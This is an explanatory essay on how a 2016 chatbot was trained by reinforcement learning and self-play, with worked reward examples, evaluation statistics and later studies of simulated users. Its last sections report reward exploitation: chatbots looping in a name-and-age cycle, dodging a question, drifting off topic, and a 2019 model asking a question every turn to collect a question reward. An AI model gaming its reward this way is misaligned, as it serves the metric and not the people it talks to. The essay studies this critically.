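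Without the division by length, the backward half of r3 is the same kind of reward, except that the backward model is no longer trained. The bound doesn't contain the forward half.

Zhang, Galley and colleagues call their method a more principled version of the 2015 one, and in theory it is, but the measured improvement was small. Judges preferred their best system to reranking by 51.6% to 48.4% for informativeness, and relevance was about even (49.7% to 50.3%). That system was also trained against a second network that learned to tell generated replies from human ones, so the gain may not come from the mutual-information bound. The researchers also weighted the two parts of the objective by hand, with 0.1 for mutual information.

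Researchers training newer language models still have to choose between exact mutual information and a substitute. *InfoMem* (2026) trains agents that take notes on long documents and rewards them with a pointwise score for a single example, because mutual information over the whole distribution is hard to estimate reliably. *How You Begin is How You Reason* (2026) uses a backward bound like the one above and warns that a careless shortcut in the forward version produces a score that is no longer mutual information.

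### Adding up the three rewards

Li and colleagues combined their formulas into a single reward for each reply,

r = 0.25 × r1 + 0.25 × r2 + 0.5 × r3,

and gave no reason for these weights. Coherence appears to count for as much as the other two together. But a policy gradient responds to differences in reward, so the influence of each formula also depends on how much it varies between replies.

Take two invented replies to the same message, one on topic and one off topic, that are equally easy to answer:

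| | r1 | Cosine with the speaker's last turn | r2 | r3 | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On-topic reply | 2.0 | 0.9 | 0.105 | −4.0 | −1.474 |
| Off-topic reply | 2.0 | 0.1 | 2.303 | −5.0 | −1.424 |

The off-topic reply loses 0.5 on coherence but gains 0.55 on novelty, so it wins by 0.05. The coherence penalty reflects a large difference in probability, because r3 averages over words. If the reply has ten words and the whole drop of 1.0 in r3 comes from the forward term, the off-topic reply is about 22,000 times less probable in its context under the seq2seq model than an on-topic reply of the same length.

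With these weights, a reply can give up half a point of r3 for every point it gains on r2 without lowering its total reward. Li and colleagues print no reward values, so it is unknown how often the trained chatbot faced this choice. But they noticed that it sometimes moved to a less relevant topic mid-conversation, and they attributed this to a "tradeoff between relevance and less repetitiveness" in the reward. The logarithm in r2 makes the trade especially easy. If r2 were one minus the cosine, the on-topic reply would score −1.475, higher than the other reply's −1.775.

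## How did a chatbot learn by talking to a copy of itself?

A reward formula can only score replies the chatbot has produced, so the result of training also depends on which replies it tries and in which conversations. Li and colleagues trained their chatbot first to imitate film dialogue, then to raise the mutual-information score of single replies, and finally to raise the full reward over simulated conversations. They call this an "AlphaGo-style strategy", after the program that learned Go from human games and then improved by playing against itself.

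### Stage 1: imitating film dialogue

The first stage was ordinary maximum-likelihood training on OpenSubtitles, a public collection of film subtitles. This gave about 80 million training pairs, each made up of a line and the two lines before it. The seq2seq network used attention, which lets it use every word of the input each time it picks a new word. *Teaching Machines to Converse* explains that without attention the network processes the input only once, and the input's influence weakens as the reply gets longer.

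The trained network and the backward model then stayed fixed and served as scorers, while a copy of the trained network became the policy.

Building on this network also led to the choice of a policy gradient over the main alternative, Q-learning. In Q-learning, a network estimates the total future reward of each possible action, and the program picks the action with the highest estimate. But a seq2seq model outputs probabilities, which can be very different from expected rewards. A ten-word reply might have a probability of one in a billion and an expected future reward of −4, so a Q-learning network that started from stage 1 would begin with estimates that were wrong by orders of magnitude. A policy gradient avoids this problem because the policy is itself a probability distribution over replies, so training can start from a chatbot that already speaks plausibly and adjust it.

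Q-learning has a second difficulty here, which the dissertation mentions in general terms. A program that picks the action with the highest estimate has to search all the actions, and a chatbot has infinitely many possible replies.

### Stage 2: training on mutual information

Before simulating conversations, Li and colleagues trained the policy on the coherence reward alone. The stage 1 network gave dull replies so often that reinforcement learning would have had little variety to work with, and a policy gradient can only strengthen replies that the chatbot samples. In stage 2, the policy generated a list of candidate replies to each input, the two fixed networks scored every candidate, and the score served as the reward in the REINFORCE update. The aim was to train the network to directly produce the kind of replies that the 2015 reranking ranked highly.

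Sampling whole replies from the start of training would have been risky, since one strange early word can spoil the rest. Li and colleagues therefore borrowed a gradual schedule from *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015). For a reply of T words, the network learns the first L words by imitation (maximum likelihood) and the remaining T − L by reinforcement learning (policy gradient), and L gradually falls to zero. In the 2015 paper, L typically fell by two or three words at a time. With steps of two, a ten-word reply would start with eight words learned by imitation and two by reinforcement learning, then six and four, until reinforcement learning covered the whole reply.

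*Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016) tried the method on picture captions and found it very sensitive to how quickly the imitated part shrinks. Li and colleagues say only that they reduced L gradually, so anyone repeating the experiment has to guess the schedule.

In stage 2, another neural network read each message and predicted a baseline for it. A single average reward is a poor baseline when some messages are harder to answer than others. If typical replies score −3 for an awkward message and −1 for an easy one, updates with a baseline of −2 would discourage almost all replies to the awkward message and encourage almost all replies to the easy one.

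Li and colleagues modelled their baseline network on the one in *Reinforcement Learning Neural Turing Machines* (2015), which reads the whole input first and then, at each step, predicts the reward still to come before it receives the action taken at that step. In the 2016 description, the baseline network takes both the message and the generated reply as input. This could matter because the dissertation's proof that a baseline adds no bias assumes that the baseline is the same whichever reply the chatbot picks. A network given the finished reply could learn to predict its score exactly. The difference between score and baseline would then shrink to zero for good and bad replies alike, and the chatbot would stop learning. This would not happen if the network received only the words generated so far, as in the 2015 design. Li and colleagues do not say which version they used.

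### Stage 3: the simulated conversation

In the last stage, two agents talked to each other. The program gave the first agent a line from the subtitles, and the agents then alternated replies, each seeing only the previous two turns.

Li and colleagues wanted openings that were easy to answer, so they took 10 million subtitle lines and kept the 0.8 million least likely to make the seq2seq model reply "I don't know what you are talking about". That sentence is also on the list of replies used to compute the ease-of-answering reward, so the chatbot practised only on openings that scored well on part of its reward. This probably made training smoother, but it gave the chatbot little practice with the vague or confusing openings that real users type, where early chatbots most needed help.

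At each turn the program generated five candidate replies, each leading to a different conversation, so the number of possible conversations grew from 25 after two turns to 3,125 after five. Exploring all of them would take 3,905 replies per opening, or more than three billion for the 0.8 million openings. Training therefore began with conversations of two turns and gradually lengthened them to a maximum of five. Li and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of their method, since they could explore only "a very small number of candidates and simulated turns".

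This exponential growth in computation comes from following every branch. A policy gradient can also work from a single sampled path, which needs only five replies for five turns. Gao and colleagues, whose survey shares two authors with the 2016 paper, describe the training as using one sampled conversation per update. This is hard to reconcile with five candidates per step, unless the program generated the candidates and then followed only one.

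The quantity that stage 3 tries to increase is the expected total reward of a conversation,

J(θ) = E[R(a₁) + R(a₂) + … + R(a_T)],

where

- θ stands for the parameters of the policy network;
- a₁ to a_T are the replies in the conversation, and T is their number;
- R(aᵢ) is the combined reward for reply aᵢ, given the two turns before it;
- E is the average over the conversations that the policy might produce.

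The gradient, which shows how to change the parameters to increase J, is approximately

∇J(θ) ≈ [∇ log p(a₁ | s₁) + … + ∇ log p(a_T | s_T)] × [R(a₁) + … + R(a_T)],

where sᵢ is the pair of turns before reply aᵢ. The sign ≈ is there because the program uses sampled conversations instead of averaging over all possible ones.

### One update by hand

In the invented example used to discuss the combined reward, an on-topic reply scored −1.474 and an off-topic reply scored −1.424. Suppose the conversation is one reply long, the policy gives each reply a probability of 0.5, and the baseline is −1.45. If the chatbot samples the off-topic reply, the reward is 0.026 above the baseline, so the update makes that reply more probable. If it samples the on-topic reply, the reward is 0.024 below the baseline, so the update makes that reply less probable and the off-topic one more probable.

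With the simplest two-reply policy and a step size of 1, an update on either sampled reply raises the probability of the off-topic reply from 0.500 to about 0.503. After roughly 270 such updates, that probability would be 0.9.

The gradient that Li and colleagues print for stage 3 has no baseline, though they may have kept the one from stage 2. Both rewards in this example are negative, so without a baseline each update makes the sampled reply less likely. Sampling the off-topic reply would cut that reply's probability from 0.50 to 0.33, while sampling the on-topic reply would raise the off-topic reply's probability to 0.68. The average update is the same as with a baseline, but individual updates are more than fifty times as large, so the chatbot needs far more samples to learn the small difference between the replies.

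Which reply the updates favour depends on the exact formula for novelty. Gao and colleagues give a different version, which passes the cosine through a sigmoid (a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1) before taking the logarithm. This version is defined for every cosine and has no extreme values. With the same cosines and weights, the on-topic reply would score 0.42 higher, so the updates would favour it. Their version also compares each turn with the other speaker's previous turn, so it may be a loose summary of the 2016 reward. If the program did use this version, the chatbot had much less to gain from changing the subject than the 2016 formula implies.

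### Credit for rewards already earned

The gradient multiplies every reply's term by the same total reward, so each reply gets credit for all the rewards in the conversation, including those earned before it. A dead end can therefore lower the credit for the reply that led to it, as intended, but a bad first reply also lowers the credit for the fifth.

Suppose two simulated conversations differ only in their first reply, which earns −2.5 in one and −1.5 in the other. The same three replies follow in both, each earning −1.0, so the totals are −5.5 and −4.5. With a baseline of −5.0, the update discourages the last reply in the first conversation and encourages it in the second, even though the reply and its reward are the same.

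The usual remedy is to credit each reply only with its own reward and those that come later. The last reply would then get −1.0 in both conversations. The average gradient stays the same, because the earlier rewards are already fixed when the chatbot picks a reply, so they cancel out across the possible replies, as a baseline does. The noise does change, which would have mattered here if each update really used one sampled conversation.

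Crediting each reply only with the rewards from that point on also calls for a separate baseline at each position. In a five-turn conversation, the first reply is credited with five rewards and the last with only one, so no single baseline suits both. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2018) uses separate baselines for the words of a translation, adding up the rewards from each word onward and subtracting a baseline predicted for that step. Giving every action the same credit does less harm in a game where the only reward comes at the end, as in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017), because no action is credited with rewards that came before it. Li and colleagues, by contrast, gave a reward after every reply.

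### Did the partner learn too?

The 2016 paper doesn't specify whether the two agents in stage 3 were one policy playing both parts or a policy that learned and a partner that stayed fixed. The dissertation repeats the paper's account without clarifying this.

The evidence is mixed on whether both agents were learning or only the first. The information-flow reward is meant to make "each agent" contribute something new, which suggests that both were. But in the paper's notation, p stands for the first agent's turns and q for the second's, and every reply in the printed gradient follows a p and then a q. Taken literally, the sum covers only the first agent's replies.

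Gao and colleagues state that the partner was a standard seq2seq model acting as a "user simulator", separate from the agent being trained. But their formula for the gradient includes the probability of every turn, and a fixed partner's turns would add nothing to the gradient because their probabilities do not depend on the policy's parameters. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Dialogue Model Training Via Reinforcement Learning* (2019) offers weaker support for a fixed partner. It trained two dialogue agents at the same time and identifies almost no earlier system that had done so. A fixed partner seems somewhat more likely, but these sources do not settle the question.

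If both agents learn, each one practises against a partner that keeps changing. *Emergence of Communication in an Interactive World with Consistent Speakers* (2018) gives this as one reason why policy gradients failed in its experiments, where the speaker's reward depended on the listener's policy and vice versa. Two learners can also drift into a private language that scores well but that no person would use. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) saw their agents move away from human language when they updated both, so they kept one fixed and added an imitation update after every four reinforcement updates. Li and colleagues describe no imitation in stage 3, which left the coherence reward as the main thing keeping the agents' language close to ordinary English.

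The chatbot in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog* (2019) trained by talking to a fixed copy of itself, so its partner did not change as it learned. But a chatbot trained this way can get better at handling that one partner's habits without getting better at conversation.

### What the simulated partner left out

Lewis and colleagues could measure this problem because they worked on negotiation, where success is easy to score. Two speakers had to divide a few books, hats and balls by exchanging messages. Each had private values for the items, worth 10 points in total, and both got nothing if they failed to agree. The researchers trained a network to imitate 5,808 negotiations between people, then had a copy of it practise against the fixed original for 4,086 simulated conversations, with the final score as the reward.

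| Training | Average score against the simulated partner | Average score against people | Deals reached with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 5.4 | 4.7 | 76.5% |
| Imitation, then reinforcement learning | 7.1 | 4.3 | 67.3% |

Training raised the agent's score by 1.7 points against the partner it had practised with, but lowered it by 0.4 against people, because more of them walked away without a deal. When a deal was made, the trained agent scored slightly higher than the imitator (6.4 versus 6.2). Lewis and colleagues report that people often took nothing rather than give in to a stubborn opponent. Their goal-driven agents tended to repeat the same demand in different words, which worked better on the simulated partner than on people.

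The reward in this experiment was exact because a program can count points. Only the partner was artificial, and that was enough to turn a gain into a loss. The 2016 training approximated both the partner and the reward, so there is little reason to expect a smaller gap there.

The chatbot's simulated partner could not get bored. The training schedule set the length of each conversation and neither agent could leave early, so a tedious reply never shortened the conversation.

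The partner's objections had little effect. If the partner answered "You already asked me that", that answer did not lower the question's score, because none of the formulas used the partner's actual answer to score a reply. The objection could matter only by changing the rewards of later replies, which were added to the shared total.

Both agents also saw only two turns of history, so the partner could not detect when the chatbot contradicted something it had said at the start. Because the two had learned from the same subtitles, they were unlikely to misunderstand each other the way two people with different knowledge do. A seq2seq model will respond to almost any input, even one that would confuse a person. Practice with such a partner does little to teach a chatbot to explain itself or to check whether the other speaker has understood.

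The problem persists in newer language models. *Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (2024) used a modified version of the books, hats and balls game. Training by self-play made the models' dialogues less diverse and did not appear to teach them negotiation tactics, although the researchers saw the results as a promising first sign.

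## Did human judges prefer the chatbot trained on these rewards?

Judges preferred the trained chatbot by a wide margin when they read whole simulated conversations, and by a narrow margin when they read single replies. Li and colleagues compared it with their 2015 mutual information model, which reranks a list of candidate replies. The judges read the chatbots' output but did not talk to either chatbot, and the conversations came from the same kind of two-agent simulation used for training.

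### Longer conversations and more varied replies

Li and colleagues also compared the two chatbots, and the plain seq2seq model, on automatic measures:

| Measure | Seq2seq | Mutual information | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average length of a simulated conversation, in turns | 2.68 | 3.40 | 4.48 |
| Different words, divided by all words generated | 0.0062 | 0.011 | 0.017 |
| Different two-word sequences, divided by all words generated | 0.015 | 0.031 | 0.041 |
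| BLEU | 1.17 | 1.44 | 1.28 |

To measure length, Li and colleagues gave each system 1,000 opening lines and let it talk to itself. A conversation ended when an agent gave a dull reply or repeated itself. A reply counted as dull if it matched one of eight phrases, and as a repeat if it shared more than 80% of its words with the same speaker's previous turn. Every conversation also had to stop before the eighth turn. They concede that phrase matching misses some dull replies and wrongly flags others, but say it "works pretty well in practice".

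The trained chatbot kept going for about one turn longer than the mutual information model, averaging 4.48 turns against 3.40 in the full test. The averages in the paper's two sample dialogues are similar, at 5 turns for the trained chatbot and 3.5 for the mutual information model. The mutual information model lasts four turns in the restroom dialogue before an agent repeats its farewell, and three turns in the age dialogue before one says "I don't know what you are talking about". From the same openings, the trained chatbot lasts six turns and four turns before it says that sentence too.

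All three systems scored low on variety. The trained chatbot used 17 different words for every 1,000 it generated, against 11 for the mutual information model and about 6 for the seq2seq model. This ratio falls as the amount of text grows, because new words become rarer, so the scores are comparable only if the systems generated similar amounts of text, and Li and colleagues don't give the totals. The ratio also doesn't measure whether a reply fits the message, so a chatbot that answered at random from a large stock of sentences would score well.

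Li and colleagues report BLEU, which measures overlap with human replies, only in a footnote because they doubted that it tracks quality. They remark that the trained chatbot does worse on it, which they find unsurprising because the system no longer trains to imitate people. The printed figures only partly support that remark, since the trained chatbot scores below the mutual information model but above the seq2seq model, the only system trained purely by imitation.

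The 2016 footnote may have swapped two BLEU scores. In the 2015 tests on film dialogue, the seq2seq model scored 1.28 and reranking scored 1.44. The footnote also lists 1.44 for the mutual information model, but it lists 1.28 for the trained chatbot. If the scores were swapped, the trained chatbot had the lowest BLEU of the three, which would fit the remark. *Teaching Machines to Converse* repeats the footnote with the same figures.

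Before the simulated conversations began, the chatbot had already gone through a stage of reinforcement learning on the coherence reward alone. Li and colleagues acknowledge that the final chatbot benefits from this stage, but they report no scores for a chatbot that stopped there, or for one trained without the ease-of-answering reward or without the information-flow reward. The results therefore measure the gains from the whole procedure and can't show how much of them came from talking to a simulated partner.

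### What the judges chose

Li and colleagues hired crowdworkers to compare the trained chatbot's output with that of the mutual information model. Three judges looked at each item, and they could declare a tie. In one test, they chose the better of two replies to the same message. In another, they chose the reply that was easier to respond to. In the last, they chose the higher-quality of two simulated five-turn conversations.

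| Test | Judgements | Trained chatbot won | Trained chatbot lost | Tie | z if all judgements were independent | z if the three judges always agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of a single reply | 1,500 (500 items) | 40% | 36% | 24% | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| Ease of responding to a single reply | 1,500 (500 items) | 52% | 23% | 25% | 13.0 | 7.5 |
| Quality of a whole conversation | 600 (200 items) | 72% | 12% | 16% | 16.0 | 9.3 |

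The paper reports no significance tests, so the last two columns are calculated from its percentages. For the quality of single replies, about 600 of 1,500 judgements favoured the trained chatbot and 540 favoured the other, so the judge had a preference in 1,140. If the chatbots were equally good, each of these preferences would be like a coin toss, and the difference between the two counts would have a standard deviation of √1,140, or about 34. The observed difference of 60 is 1.8 standard deviations, which is the z value. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about once in 13 tries. The usual threshold for significance is a z of 1.96, or one in 20.

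Even that calculation overstates the evidence, because three judges who look at the same pair of replies will often choose alike. If they always agreed, the test would contain only 500 separate judgements, with about 200 favouring the trained chatbot and 180 the other, and z would fall to 1.0. The correct z lies between 1.0 and the earlier figure. Li and colleagues also say that the trained chatbot brought no significant improvement here.

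They explain this by noting that the training aimed to raise long-term reward, not to predict the next line. That explanation is incomplete, because the coherence reward did score single replies. But that reward was a version of the score the mutual information model uses to rerank its candidates. The chatbot roughly tied with that model, as we would expect of a chatbot that has learned to produce the replies the reranker would choose.

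The other two results are far too large to be due to chance, however much the judges agreed with each other. Among judges who had a preference between conversations, those who chose the trained chatbot outnumbered those who chose its rival six to one. The remaining question is how well these choices measure the chatbot's ability to converse with people.

### The overlap between training and testing

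The ease-of-answering reward (r1) used a seq2seq model in place of a human listener. In the test of ease, people judged the same quality directly, and the trained chatbot won 52% to 23%. This shows that the training made replies easier to answer, as intended, and is evidence that the model was a workable substitute for a listener, at least for short replies to film lines.

Replies that are easier to respond to aren't necessarily better. When asked "How old are you?", the mutual information model said "I'm 16", and the trained chatbot said "I'm 16, why are you asking?" The second reply is easier to respond to, but it answers the question no better. Adding a question is the simplest way to win a comparison on ease of response, and the trained chatbot often did so.

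According to the instructions reproduced in the dissertation, judges saw two short exchanges with the same first line and decided which second line was easier to respond to, a task estimated to take about one minute. The instructions promised a bonus to workers whose answers for a task were consistent with each other. This discourages careless clicking, but it also pays judges to guess what the others will choose, and a line with a question mark is an obvious choice. The bonus also makes the judgements less independent, although a z of 7.5 is large enough to allow for considerable dependence.

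The length measure overlaps with the training even more closely. It treats a conversation as over at the first dull phrase or repeat, which r1 and the information-flow reward (r2) were meant to prevent. Both r1 and the measure use a list of eight dull phrases, but the paper doesn't say whether the lists are identical. It prints only one phrase from the measure's list, "I don't know", and that is not one of the two it prints from r1's list.

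A conversation could therefore last longer by this measure without getting better. The count would rise if a chatbot learned to replace the listed phrases with other empty remarks. The name-and-age cycle that Li and colleagues print from their trained chatbot would run to the limit and count as one of the longest conversations in the test, because no speaker says the same thing twice in a row. The measure can also end a conversation too early, when someone has a good reason to say "I don't know".

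The length result still shows that a change in the computed reward carried over into behaviour, because the reward depended on a fixed model's probabilities while the length measure counted what the agents actually said. A stronger test would have ended conversations at dull phrases that the reward had never used, or asked people to mark where a conversation stalled.

Of the automatic results, the variety of the replies depends least on this overlap. Li and colleagues did not reward variety across conversations, so a chatbot could have earned a high reward by steering every conversation through the same few good questions. Instead, the trained chatbot's ratio of distinct words to total words was about 1.5 times that of the mutual information model.

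### Five turns on paper

The most impressive figure, 72% against 12%, comes from judges who read transcripts of a chatbot talking to itself. In the trained chatbot's transcripts, both speakers had learned to keep a conversation going, whereas a person might have shown little interest in its questions. The result therefore combines how well the trained chatbot talks with how well it responds to talk like its own. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Open-Domain Dialog*, which let people chat with its systems, also criticizes the field for usually testing such chatbots in the environment in which they were trained, and calls live chat the more realistic test.

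The judges saw at most five turns of each dialogue, the greatest length used in the chatbot's training, and the sample dialogues show that this limit can hide failures. Two of them start from the same opening line. If that line counts as one of the five turns, a judge reading the trained chatbot's dialogue about the police station would stop at "Why?", two turns before it reaches "I don't know what you are talking about". A judge reading the mutual information model's dialogue about the restroom would see three farewells in a row. In the age dialogue, the limit hides neither model's failure, because the trained chatbot says "I don't know what you are talking about" on the fifth turn and the mutual information model says it on the fourth. Judges were also unlikely to notice longer loops, because a cycle has to repeat before a reader can recognise it.

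There is, however, a good argument for judging conversations rather than single replies. Li and colleagues set out to fix conversations that stall, and stalling is hard to see in a single reply. "See you later" is a good thing to say to someone who is leaving the room, and only the next few lines reveal that neither agent has anything else to say. When judges moved from single replies to conversations, the trained chatbot's lead grew from 4 percentage points to 60. The judges were asked about general quality and were not told to look for questions or new topics.

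Later work supports them on this point. Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019), in *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, describe a chatbot that answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry". The reply is fine on its own, but in a live chat the same chatbot had already apologised repeatedly. They also asked six to eight crowdworkers per batch to compare single replies, and the workers barely agreed. The median Cohen's kappa between pairs of judges, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.176 for film dialogue and 0.120 for Reddit conversations.

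Noisy judgements pull any comparison towards an even split. With that much disagreement, the near-tie on single replies in 2016 (40% against 36%) could hide a real but modest difference between the two chatbots.

### Do simulated conversations predict live ratings?

Researchers have practical reasons to judge conversations between bots. *Addressing Inquiries about History* (2021) notes that chats with people are costly to collect, and that chatting puts a mental strain on the people doing it, which makes their ratings unstable. The practice was common enough that *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022) compared it with other methods, including ratings of live chats. It is valid only if a chatbot that does well talking to itself also does well with people.

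Ghandeharioun and colleagues tested this with twelve chatbots, half trained on film scripts and half on Reddit conversations. People chatted with each one for at least three turns and rated it on a seven-point scale, which gave 565 ratings. The researchers then had each chatbot talk to itself in 100 conversations of ten turns. They scored these conversations with a formula that combines measures such as positive sentiment, similarity between successive turns, the use of questions and the length of replies. For each chatbot, they set the formula's weights by fitting it to the ratings of live chats with the other eleven.

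The resulting scores had correlations above 0.7 with the live ratings of quality and above 0.8 with the live ratings of empathy, while earlier automatic measures had stayed below 0.5. This is the best evidence from the period that a chatbot's conversations with itself help predict how much people will like it. The evidence is weaker than it looks, for two reasons.

A correlation over twelve chatbots is imprecise. If the measured value is 0.7, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.9.

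The chatbots trained on film scripts also generally had much lower average quality ratings (2.02 to 2.55) than those trained on Reddit (2.53 to 2.86). A score that only told the two groups apart would correlate with these ratings at about 0.83. The formula may do more than that, but the headline correlation can't prove it. The 2016 test was harder because all three of its systems had learned from the same subtitles, so a score had to distinguish between systems with the same training data.

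The method also differs from the 2016 one in that a formula scored the transcripts and no judge read them. In *SimulatorArena*, Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), three of whom had worked on the 2016 paper, looked more closely at which part of the procedure loses information. They collected 909 conversations in which crowdworkers used one of nine language models to solve a maths problem or write a document, then rated the model from 1 to 10. They also had GPT-4o play the user in simulated versions of these conversations and rate the results. The table gives the rank correlation between GPT-4o's ratings and those of the real users, over 27 groups of conversations for each task.

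| What GPT-4o rated | Maths tutoring | Document writing |
|---|---|---|
| The real conversations | 0.83 | 0.89 |
| Conversations with a simulated user who had a profile of the real one | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Conversations with a simulated user without a profile | 0.61 | 0.55 |

The evaluation was only a little weaker when the judge read a conversation without having taken part in it. Replacing the person with a simulated user weakened it more, particularly when the simulated user had no description of that person to follow. Without one, it wrote messages of about 90 words in the maths task, where people wrote about 16. The profiles came from the real users' own conversations, which probably makes the middle row look better than it should. In the 2016 test, the chatbot's partner had no profile and was at best a copy of the chatbot or of the network it started from. If the pattern holds for chit-chat,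 the lack of a human partner weakened that test more than having judges who only read the conversations.

Simulators have improved since. On the same 909 conversations, *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) found that simulators trained for the purpose gave ratings closer to real users' than prompted simulators did. But *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) reports that simulated users volunteer more information than real ones, make fewer grammar mistakes and are more easily satisfied, and warns that chatbots may therefore look better than they are.

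Tests with simulated users can also underestimate a chatbot. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, gave 18 customer-service tasks to participants in four countries and compared the results with those of simulated users. They grouped the tasks by how often the AI agent had succeeded in five attempts with a simulated user. On tasks where it had never succeeded, it succeeded with 30.8% of American participants. On tasks where it had succeeded three times in five, it succeeded with 39.0%. Some of this gap would appear even with a perfect simulator, because five attempts give only a rough estimate of the agent's success rate. Averaged over difficulty levels, the simulated and human success rates differed by 11.7 points for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

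None of these comparisons exactly matches the case of the 2016 chatbot, because the systems they rated had not trained on the score or against the simulated user later used to evaluate them. Ghandeharioun and colleagues present their self-play score as a way to evaluate a finished chatbot, and advise anyone who wants to train on it to use conversations with an outside partner or a fixed copy of the chatbot. They add that raising a single component of the score, such as the number of questions, could backfire in self-play by making the replies less diverse. In the negotiation experiment of Lewis and colleagues, reinforcement learning raised the agent's score with its practice partner but lowered it with people. Li and colleagues did not measure how well their chatbot did in conversations with people, so the judges' preference for its conversations with itself leaves open whether people would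 have enjoyed talking to it.

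## How did trained chatbots exploit the rewards?

In 2016 Li and colleagues reported that their trained chatbot sometimes got caught in long cycles and sometimes moved to a less relevant topic, which they listed as errors. It also tended to end its turns with a question, which they took as a sign that it had become more interactive. They didn't count how often any of this happened or report the rewards that such conversations earned, so the reward formulas can only suggest why the chatbot behaved this way.

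### The name-and-age cycle

In the one cycle that Li and colleagues print, an agent says its name is Daniel, its partner asks "How old are you?", and the first agent replies "Twelve. What's your name?" The partner also says its name is Daniel, and the cycle repeats with the roles swapped because it has three turns and two speakers.

| Reply | Speaker's own previous turn | Partner's message | Ends with a question? |
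|---|---|---|---|
| "Daniel." | "How old are you?" | "Twelve. What's your name?" | No |
| "How old are you?" | "Twelve. What's your name?" | "Daniel." | Yes |
| "Twelve. What's your name?" | "Daniel." | "How old are you?" | Yes |

Each reply follows naturally from the partner's message, so the coherence reward (r3) penalises them little. No turn resembles the same speaker's previous one, which satisfies the information-flow reward (r2). Two of the three replies also ask a question that anyone could answer.

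The ease-of-answering reward (r1) is the least certain of the three because it depends on a seq2seq model rather than a person. A similar model from 2015 ranked "I don't know" as its most probable answer to "How old are you?", so that question may have scored too low.

The cycle defeats the purpose of r2, because after the second time through, each agent has heard the other's name and age, and neither adds anything new. But r2 compares an agent's line only with that agent's previous one, and an agent repeats a line only every six turns of the conversation.

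The middle columns of the table also contain the agent's entire input, which is the previous two turns. That input is the same the next time through the cycle. If the program always picks the most probable reply, then once any pair of neighbouring turns recurs, everything that followed it must recur too. Picking replies at random could break the cycle, but only by chance.

A longer conversation history would be necessary to stop the repetition, but it might not be enough. In *What makes a good conversation?* (See et al., 2019), a seq2seq chatbot received the whole conversation as input and still repeated itself across turns more than in any other way. The researchers fixed this during decoding by lowering the score of any two-word sequence the chatbot had used in an earlier turn. People who then chatted with it gave it scores close to those of humans on every measure except how human it seemed.

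Extending only the reward to cover more turns wouldn't work either. If r2 compared each turn with everything the speaker had said before, the agent would lose reward for asking Daniel's age again, but the two turns it receives as input would not show whether it had already asked. Training could only teach it to ask about age less often in general.

The paper doesn't show whether reinforcement learning caused the cycles. The mutual information model already got stuck repeating "See you later", and the new rewards may have removed the shortest cycles and left the longer ones. Li and colleagues would have had to count cycles before and after training to show that the chatbot had learned to cycle.

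### Questions and changes of subject

The habit of asking questions is easier to trace to training. Li and colleagues print nine randomly chosen replies from each chatbot, and four of the trained chatbot's contain a question, compared with one of the mutual information model's. Nine replies are too few to measure a rate, but the difference matches their remark that the trained chatbot tends to hand the conversation over to the user.

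Of the four questions, "I'm 16, why are you asking?" answers the message and then asks something back. "Why?" and "About what?" are normal replies to statements. But when asked "What's your full name?", the chatbot replies only "What's yours?", which avoids the question. None of the three formulas measures whether a question was answered. The coherence reward comes closest, but it only measures how probable the words are, and people often say "What's yours?" when they exchange names.

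Li and colleagues give no example of a topic change, but they blamed the problem on a conflict between relevance and novelty. Changing the weights in the combined reward would not resolve that conflict. A higher weight on r2 would increase the reward for changing the subject, and it would not prevent the name-and-age cycle, because no speaker in that cycle repeats a turn straight away. A lower weight would reduce the penalty for saying "See you later" twice.

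### Rewards from live chats

Li and colleagues conceded that no hand-written reward could cover everything that makes a conversation good, and said that rewards would ideally come from people. Jaques, Ghandeharioun and colleagues partly did this in *Way Off-Policy Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning of Implicit Human Preferences in Dialog* (2019). They put more than 40 chatbots online, some trained on film dialogue and others on Reddit conversations, and collected 14,232 pairs of a user's message and a chatbot's reply over several months. They then computed a reward from the text of these chats and trained new chatbots on it.

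The reward had seven parts:

| What the program measured | Weight |
|---|---|
| Question words and question marks in the chatbot's reply | 0.157 |
| Laughter in the user's response, counted as "ha" | 0.153 |
| Number of words in the user's response | 0.148 |
| Positive feeling in the user's response | 0.142 |
| Whether the user's mood improved during the conversation | 0.142 |
| Similarity in meaning between the user's message and the reply | 0.138 |
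| Length of the conversation | 0.120 |

Jaques and colleagues estimated feelings with a neural network that predicts which emojis suit a text. Five of the reward's seven parts, with 70% of the weight, depend on what the user does. The other two, questions and similarity, depend on the chatbot's own reply, and questions have the largest single weight. Jaques and colleagues described the question reward as "easily exploitable by the agent itself".

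The rule for questions gave 0.5 for a reply with one of six question words (how, what, where, why, when, who) and another 0.5 for a question mark. The reply "What?" would earn the full 1, but "Do you like dogs?" would earn 0.5 because it contains no listed word. "I know what you mean" would also earn 0.5, although it isn't a question.

Ninety crowdworkers chatted with the trained chatbots, for at least three turns each, and gave 718 ratings. Unlike the 2016 tests, these were live chats in which people could type anything.

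### A question every turn

Jaques and colleagues' simplest version, Batch Q, used Q-learning and treated each possible next word as an action. It started from a chatbot already trained to imitate human conversation, called the prior, but nothing in the training kept it close to the prior.

Batch Q asked a question in every turn and used all 30 words that the program allowed. One reply in the printed sample starts with "where did you say to me?" and goes on to "you are so good for you". Two replies in the sample break off mid-phrase, as if the program had cut them at the limit. The third reply opens with the same words as the first. The 2016 information-flow reward would not have penalised this repetition, because a different reply came between the two.

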